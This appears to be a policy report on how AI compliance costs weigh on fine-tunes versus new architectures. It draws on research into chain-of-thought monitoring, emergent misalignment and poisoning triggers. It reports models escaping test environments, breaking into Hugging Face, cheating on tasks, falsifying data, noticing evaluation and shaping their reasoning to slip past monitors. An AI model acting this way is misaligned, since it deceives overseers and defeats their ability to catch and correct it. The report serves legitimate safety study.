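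Both pauses resulted from failures, which delay a developer much more than routine tests do. A model that passes its evaluations may wait a week or two, but one that breaks out of its test environment can hold up every other model that uses the same systems. A developer's expected delay therefore depends mostly on how likely its models are to fail. Nobody knows whether new architectures fail more often. As far as OpenAI's own accounts explain its pauses, neither had anything to do with an unfamiliar architecture. They happened because the models had become good at attacking computers and the barriers around them were too weak.

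### What makes a developer test again

OpenAI's rules for itself mostly depend on what a model can do. The company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and EU requirements. The framework sorts models into risk tiers, none of which refers to how a model works inside. For example, a model reaches the third tier for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

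Every model that the framework covers goes through relatively quick tests before release, which can help rule out that it has reached a higher tier. To judge whether it has, OpenAI also considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and evaluations by outside organisations. A fine-tuned model that has become much better at hacking should therefore get more testing than a new architecture that is no more capable than existing models. Developers that have signed the EU's Code follow a similar principle when they decide whether an old assessment still holds.

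OpenAI's older set of rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, when much of it was already out of date.

A new architecture can still cost more to assess, as it can under the EU's Code, because OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. OpenAI took on this expense with Astra, applying its strictest security from early August although it didn't confirm the model's Critical rating until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

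Monitoring depends more directly on architecture. A detector that reads one model's internal activity would need adjusting for the next, and might need a complete redesign for a model that processes information differently. The later stages of OpenAI's system rely partly on written reasoning, which a new design might not produce. Research mentioned by Fortune (2026) has found that even current models' written reasoning doesn't always include the real reasons for their behavior.

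At the end of November, OpenAI proposed a shared requirement that developers prove their safeguards work before they take models past agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. If developers adopted it, an architecture with hidden reasoning could fail even if it did well on every other test. OpenAI would partly use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to judge when a model reaches a limit. Pre-training improves perplexity directly, while reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without improving its perplexity. Relying on perplexity too heavily would therefore give developers a reason to stop pre-training sooner and do more training afterwards.

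Another OpenAI proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would have the opposite effect. It argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that improved an old base model in five runs would have to prepare the documents five times, although it could presumably reuse much of the text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds separate safeguards for research, use by staff and release to the public. The safeguards at each stage apply to both new and old architectures.

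### Has any developer changed what it builds?

The clearest example is OpenAI's decision to postpone its largest reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI moved to smaller steps for safety reasons, but the change was temporary as described, concerned the size of a training run rather than the choice of architecture, and was voluntary.

Delayed European launches are weaker evidence that compliance costs change what developers build. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release a forthcoming image-and-text Llama model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Meta built the model anyway and offered it elsewhere. A developer that can sell a model in most of the world has little reason to redesign it for one market, so a late launch is better evidence of where rules are expensive than of how they affect research. Privacy law can also delay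 a European launch, whatever the AI Act requires.

If the EU's compute threshold changed what developers build, models should bunch just below 10^25 FLOP, as French companies do just below 50 employees. Few developers publish their training compute precisely enough to check this. Nagrath cites an Epoch AI count of 12 developers that have probably crossed the threshold, 7 of them American and 1 European. The threshold evidently doesn't stop companies that want to compete at the frontier, though the count leaves out any that chose to stay below it. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 probably still exceeded the threshold and so would still face the EU's heavier duties.

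Compliance costs probably didn't cause the growth of post-training, although it looks most like their predicted effect because it consists of improving existing models instead of building new ones. OpenAI released o1, the first of its models built this way, in 2024, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. OpenAI also had strong technical reasons for the change, including its trouble with pre-training. The expensive safety measures of 2026 applied mainly to reinforcement learning, so if compliance costs had been driving the choice, they should by then have been pushing OpenAI back toward pre-training.

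There is no good evidence yet that any frontier developer has chosen a familiar architecture to save on compliance costs. Developers would have little reason to announce such a choice, and a project that a company never started leaves no record. But the amounts involved also make a large effect unlikely at the frontier for now. If evaluation costs a few per cent of the research budget, it could decide between two nearly equal projects, but it would rarely outweigh a real technical advantage.

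Evaluation can take a much larger share of a small company's budget. If a start-up has $5 million to try a new architecture and the tests cost $1 million, it loses a fifth of its research money. The same tests would take 0.02% of a $5 billion budget. Compute thresholds currently spare most start-ups the heaviest duties, but future rules might not.

### Automated compliance

AI may reduce these costs. O'Keefe and Frazier call this automated compliance, and expect AI systems to run evaluations, compile the reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. The two generally disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI, but both think cheaper compliance would reduce the conflict between safety and innovation.

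An "automatability trigger" is a proposed clause that would bring a regulation into force only once AI could do the compliance work for less than a set amount. A legislature could then pass a testing law early without burdening companies before the tools existed. Small companies should benefit most, because they can't spread the cost of a compliance department over large sales.

Some of the automation has already happened. During the September pause, OpenAI had its own AI agents try to escape from its isolated systems, and they found vulnerabilities its staff hadn't known about. But KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more three weeks after training resumed. The company's monitoring is also largely automatic, but it still uses 20% as much computing as the work it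 covers. That makes for a large computing bill, though no company could have afforded to pay people to do the same monitoring.

Other costs will remain even if AI does all the paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier separate administrative costs, such as preparing reports, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. They expect AI to remove a smaller share of compliance costs than does the law professor Paul Ohm, who has argued that these costs will fall close to zero. OpenAI's experience supports their view, since writing an incident report faster would not have saved the training run that the company had to abandon.

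Automation could also widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar designs. In the worked example, a fine-tune was worth 20 and cost 10, and a new architecture was worth 150 and cost 100. Suppose each needs routine tests that cost 5, and the new architecture also needs research into new tests, which costs 15.

| What AI automates | Testing cost (fine-tune / new) | Return on fine-tune | Return on new architecture |
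|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 / 20 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Four-fifths of the routine tests | 1 / 16 | 1.82 | 1.29 |
| Four-fifths of all the testing work | 1 / 4 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Automating routine tests makes both projects cheaper, but it cuts the cost of the fine-tune far more, because a developer can already rerun existing tests on it. The cost of the new architecture will fall substantially only when AI can also invent suitable tests for it. That may not take long, since AI systems now do a good deal of original research.

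The design of an automatability trigger would matter for the same reason. If officials measured compliance costs only on ordinary transformers, the law could take effect when testing was nearly free for fine-tunes but still expensive for new designs. They could avoid this by also measuring costs on an unfamiliar design.

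## Whether fine-tuned models are safer than new architectures

Extra testing for unfamiliar AI designs is easier to justify if those designs are more dangerous. Researchers have good reasons to trust familiar designs more, mainly because they have better ways to inspect them. But a little further training can make a familiar model behave very differently, and some researchers want new designs because they expect them to be safer.

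### What carries over from the base model

Developers of a fine-tuned model can reuse the base model's tests and monitoring software, and learn from the base model's past failures. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a model's internal numbers represent, should also need less adjustment for a fine-tuned model than for a new architecture, because fine-tuning keeps the base model's structure.

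In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning. The recordings helped predict how well the models would answer the same questions after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned models' average scores usually differed significantly from the base models', so studying a base model can help developers decide where to test a fine-tuned version but can't replace the tests.

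Developers can also apply what they learn from incidents to later models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators reconstructed the attack partly by reading the reasoning the models had written during it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its system for monitoring this reasoning would probably have caught the attack if the system had been running. These methods help with later models only if those models also write out their reasoning in a form people can read.

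### How monitors read a model's reasoning

Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought. Models that were about to cheat on a task have sometimes written "Let's hack" there first. If a monitor, usually another AI model, finds something suspicious in the chain of thought, the developer can block the model's action or ask a person to review it.

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations made the case for this method in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argued that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, and that a transformer must do so on hard enough tasks. A transformer produces each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as a token that the model writes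 and then reads. A calculation with more steps than the stack allows therefore has to pass through the text.

This also explains why written reasoning can mislead on easy tasks. A model that can reach the answer without the text may write a justification that had nothing to do with its answer. Google DeepMind's alignment team, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), expects the text to be more informative on difficult tasks, which include many of the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues were more cautious about whether the worst harms always need long reasoning, and warned that a model could write harmless-looking steps while the incriminating part stayed hidden.

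The position paper called this opportunity fragile. Developers could lose it by adopting architectures that reason in internal numbers, but they could also lose it by fine-tuning an ordinary transformer. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers may make the model's written reasoning drift from ordinary language, and rewarding reasoning that looks good may teach the model to hide reasoning that doesn't. Even training a model to give pleasing answers can change how it writes its reasoning.

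The paper recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to use a new architecture. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that safety cases based on monitoring a model's reasoning work only if leading models keep resembling today's language models with readable reasoning. Developers might meet this condition by training a second model to translate a model's less readable reasoning into text.

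### Architectures with more room for hidden reasoning

A looped transformer passes information through the same layers several times before it produces the next token. A model with 48 layers and four loops performs 192 layers' worth of steps per token without extra parameters. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing. A testing requirement that costs a few per cent of a development budget would do little to discourage a developer from seeking savings that large. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers the harm to monitoring a significant drawback of architectures with hidden reasoning, but one that developers must weigh against other considerations.

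Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that a model can perform without passing through something people can read. It grows roughly as follows:

Ordinary transformer: L × (log T + log D)

Model with recurrent layers: (L + T) × log D

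L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the text, and D is the number of values in each internal record. A transformer's attention mechanism processes all the earlier tokens at once, so a longer text adds little depth. Recurrent layers pass unreadable information from one token to the next, so every token can add another step. With 50 layers, 100,000 tokens, 4,096 values and base-2 logarithms, the formulas give about 1,400 for the transformer and 1.2 million for the recurrent model. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures show the difference in how depth grows, not the actual depths.

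The answer depends on what counts as readable, as Google DeepMind found with DiffusionGemma. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing internal numbers from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it was adapted from. The researchers then reduced the information in the internal numbers to a few likely words for each position in the text. The model did as well as before on benchmarks, and many of the words were guesses at the final text. If the numbers count as readable on this basis, DiffusionGemma's depth is only 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

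Google DeepMind also adapted existing monitoring tests to DiffusionGemma and found it about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. So an unfamiliar design did well once someone had paid to develop suitable tests. The researchers warn that other designs, or the same design after much more reinforcement learning, could be far less transparent.

A version of this measure from Redwood Research could make regulation more predictable. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), developers can calculate it before training, using the architecture, the training recipe and the way they plan to run the model. They would then know early whether a design was likely to need additional tests. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood asks companies to report the depth of all their most capable models, including unreleased prototypes, with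 outside verification. It points out that abandoning an unsuitable architecture is cheaper early in development.

### Monitoring became harder in 2026

GPT-6 Astra is the most prominent test of these concerns. The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the method and taking it further.

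OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and often left out the evidence a monitor would need. It was also much better at following instructions about how to word its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed them 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking hardly ever (1.7%). A model with this much control over its reasoning text could leave out whatever a monitor looks for.

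Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide essential reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks it can do without written steps, though that set of tasks is growing.

Astra's architecture may not be why it is harder to monitor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the model's greater control over its reasoning, which increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and its statement addresses only part of the decline in monitorability. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about their own newest models. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more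 challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though still legible.

A controlled experiment in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) also gave mixed results. It used small models whose number of loops could be changed after training. In one task, a user suggested the correct answer to a logic problem, and a monitor checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned relying on the suggestion. The researchers told the model to conceal that it had. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight, the smaller model's monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but changed little on the other five tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The main experiment used only one family of models, none with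 more than 2.6 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about Astra.

The evidence is clearer that training can make an ordinary model harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that badly specified rewards can have this effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained one model to shorten its reasoning, which made the text less complete and less clear. Further training recovered 56% of that loss on a set of science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. They also trained a programming model to cheat without admitting it. A monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating before corrective training and 37.4% afterward.

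A fine-tune inherits its base model's limit on hidden reasoning, but a monitor that worked well on the base model may work badly on the fine-tune. Davies and Bearman recommend five indicators for tracking this. They found that none of the three largest American developers publishes all five, although each has been reported by at least one of them.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change what a model tries to do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

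Training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This happened to models trained on insecure code, but not when the code was secure or when the user had asked for insecure code for a security class. The apparent intention behind the examples therefore mattered more than the code itself.

Later experiments produced the effect in many other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found it after reinforcement learning as well as ordinary fine-tuning. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

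Even fine-tuning on harmless data may make a model misaligned. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences. The researchers collected 1,200 answers from the model and excluded nearly a quarter as incoherent. Of the remaining 918, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. Because so many answers were incoherent, the training may simply have damaged the model.

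Misalignment rates from different tests aren't comparable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that measured rates depend on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers, and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. It also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A regulator that set one maximum rate for all fine-tunes would therefore need to specify the test in detail.

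Checking the training data is cheaper than testing the model, but it can miss harmful effects. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed that a dataset that is harmless alone can be harmful when combined with other data. They trained a model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction that encouraged it. The model's answers to other questions were no worse than before. After they mixed in ordinary examples without that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time when given the instruction, up from 6.7%. Its behaviour under a normal instruction didn't change, so a standard test would have missed the difference.

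The researchers argue that the bad examples alone don't establish whether the bad behaviour goes with the task or with the instruction, and that adding the clean examples ties it to the instruction. They found the same pattern in a tiny program that recognises handwritten digits, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to large language models. A company that buys training data from two suppliers and checks each set separately could miss the problem.

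### Why a little training can change a lot

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code takes almost no compute by the standards of AI law. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens (an illustrative figure), one pass through them would take 3 million tokens. The EU's threshold is one-third of the base model's training compute, which for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens is more than a million times higher.

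A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour because of what the model has already learned. During pre-training on fiction, arguments and advice by all sorts of people, it learns to imitate many of them. To make the model act maliciously, fine-tuning only has to make one of those existing patterns more likely. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found internal features that resemble a misaligned character and showed that these features control the malicious behaviour.

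A model trained on insecure code could learn a narrow rule, such as to write flawed code when someone asks for a program, or it could learn to act harmfully in general, which fits the same examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research suggesting that the general version is easier to learn because it is more stable and fits the training data better. To learn the narrow rule, the model must also distinguish programming from everything else, which does not help it fit the training data.

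Most fine-tunes don't become malicious, and the experiments often used data chosen to cause trouble. The results still undermine the assumption that reviewers can judge a modification by its size, as Boeing's MCAS software did with the 737 MAX. Briefly testing the finished fine-tune on questions unrelated to its purpose would be a better check than measuring its compute, though the test could also miss triggers like those in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

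### Flaws that models share

If compliance costs lead companies to build on a few base models, many products may have the same faults. Suppose 100 products each have a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one product is flawed, but almost no chance that all of them are. If every product inherits its flaws from the same base model, there is a 99% chance that none is flawed and a 1% chance that all 100 are. The expected number of flawed products is one in both cases, but with a shared base model, flaws are less likely to occur and affect far more products when they do.

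A shared base model also makes flaws easier to correct, because a company that finds one can warn all the others. This helps with faults that appear gradually, but it helps less if an attacker can use the same weakness against every product before anyone responds.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

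Closely related models agreed far more often. Meta built one of its Llama models by adding vision to an existing language model, and it chose the same wrong answer as a related text-only model 97% of the time. Across the larger set, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and having the same developer raised it by about 7. More accurate models also made more of the same mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. Using several architectures would therefore reduce shared errors only somewhat. These are errors on exam questions, and nobody has shown that dangerous failures follow the same pattern.

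Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from anyone. If the employers had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the difference is reasonable, since employers should agree that certain applicants don't suit the job, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to try.

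Shared errors affect testing too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A developer that uses a base model to evaluate its own fine-tunes could therefore miss faults the models share.

Some traits can pass between related models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers. A second copy of the same base model, trained on those lists mixed with ordinary ones, began answering in German whenever a particular name appeared. Earlier research found that this kind of transfer requires both models to start from the same base, so training on data from an unrelated model avoids it.

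### New designs meant to be safer

Rules that raise compliance costs for new architectures would also raise them for architectures that researchers design for safety. The best-known proposal for such an architecture is Scientist AI, from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that the greatest danger comes from highly capable agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Scientist AI would instead develop theories that explain what it observes and answer questions about them, estimating the uncertainty of each answer.

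The design includes measures to stop the system from acquiring goals of its own. Its training objective would not depend on the effects of its answers, so training would not reward it for influencing people. Researchers could also restrict it to hypothetical questions, so that it would not predict the consequences of its own answers. They could use it for scientific research, to help build more capable AI safely, or to check whether another system's planned action was likely to cause harm.

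A safer design may be worth more to the public than to its developer. Suppose a new design costs 100 to develop, earns 110 from customers who value it at that amount, and prevents 40 of damage to other people. Without extra testing requirements for new designs, the developer makes 10 and society gains 50. If those requirements add 15 in costs, the developer would lose 5 and so drops the project, although society would still have gained 35 after paying for the tests. A fine-tuned model that prevented no damage could go ahead with hardly any testing.

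Someone still has to establish that the new design prevents damage. Bengio and colleagues themselves treat the emergence of unwanted goals as a risk to guard against. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence about a design that starts with less. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, a developer needs about 3,000 representative test runs without a failure. If the developer of a fine-tuned model could count 2,000 failure-free runs of its base model, they would need only 1,000 more, a third as many as for a new design.

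Emergent misalignment is a reason not to give that credit automatically. If fine-tuning has changed how the model behaves, the 2,000 earlier runs tested a different system. The developer first has to show that the results still apply, which is roughly what the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test requires. New designs could also earn partial credit. For example, DiffusionGemma's developers adapted existing monitoring tests, so they didn't have to invent all of them.

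### Familiar, weak and predictable

People often call a model low-risk because its design is familiar, its capabilities are limited, or its behavior is predictable. A model can have one of these properties without the others, as the examples in the table show.

| System | Familiar design? | Low capability? | Predictable behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-recognition program with a hidden trigger | Yes | Yes | No |
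| GPT-4o after training on insecure code | Yes | No, for its time | No |
| DiffusionGemma | No | Yes, compared with leading models | About as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Partly, if the reports of looping are right | No | Fewer violations in tests than its predecessor, but harder to monitor |
| Scientist AI | No | No, if it works as planned | Intended but unproven |

Familiarity with an architecture helps developers choose tests and interpret the results, but it doesn't prove that a model is safe. If a rule treated it as proof, the version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code would be approved and DiffusionGemma would be delayed.

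A weak model can do only limited damage, even if it behaves badly. The digit program's fault is harmless because the program can only misread a number. That protection disappears if someone makes the system more capable or connects it to powerful tools. If a weak model has never caused harm, that is little evidence that a stronger model with the same design is safe.

Predictable behaviour is the hardest of the three to establish. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Apollo therefore doesn't consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about how Astra will act when it doesn't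 think anyone is testing it.
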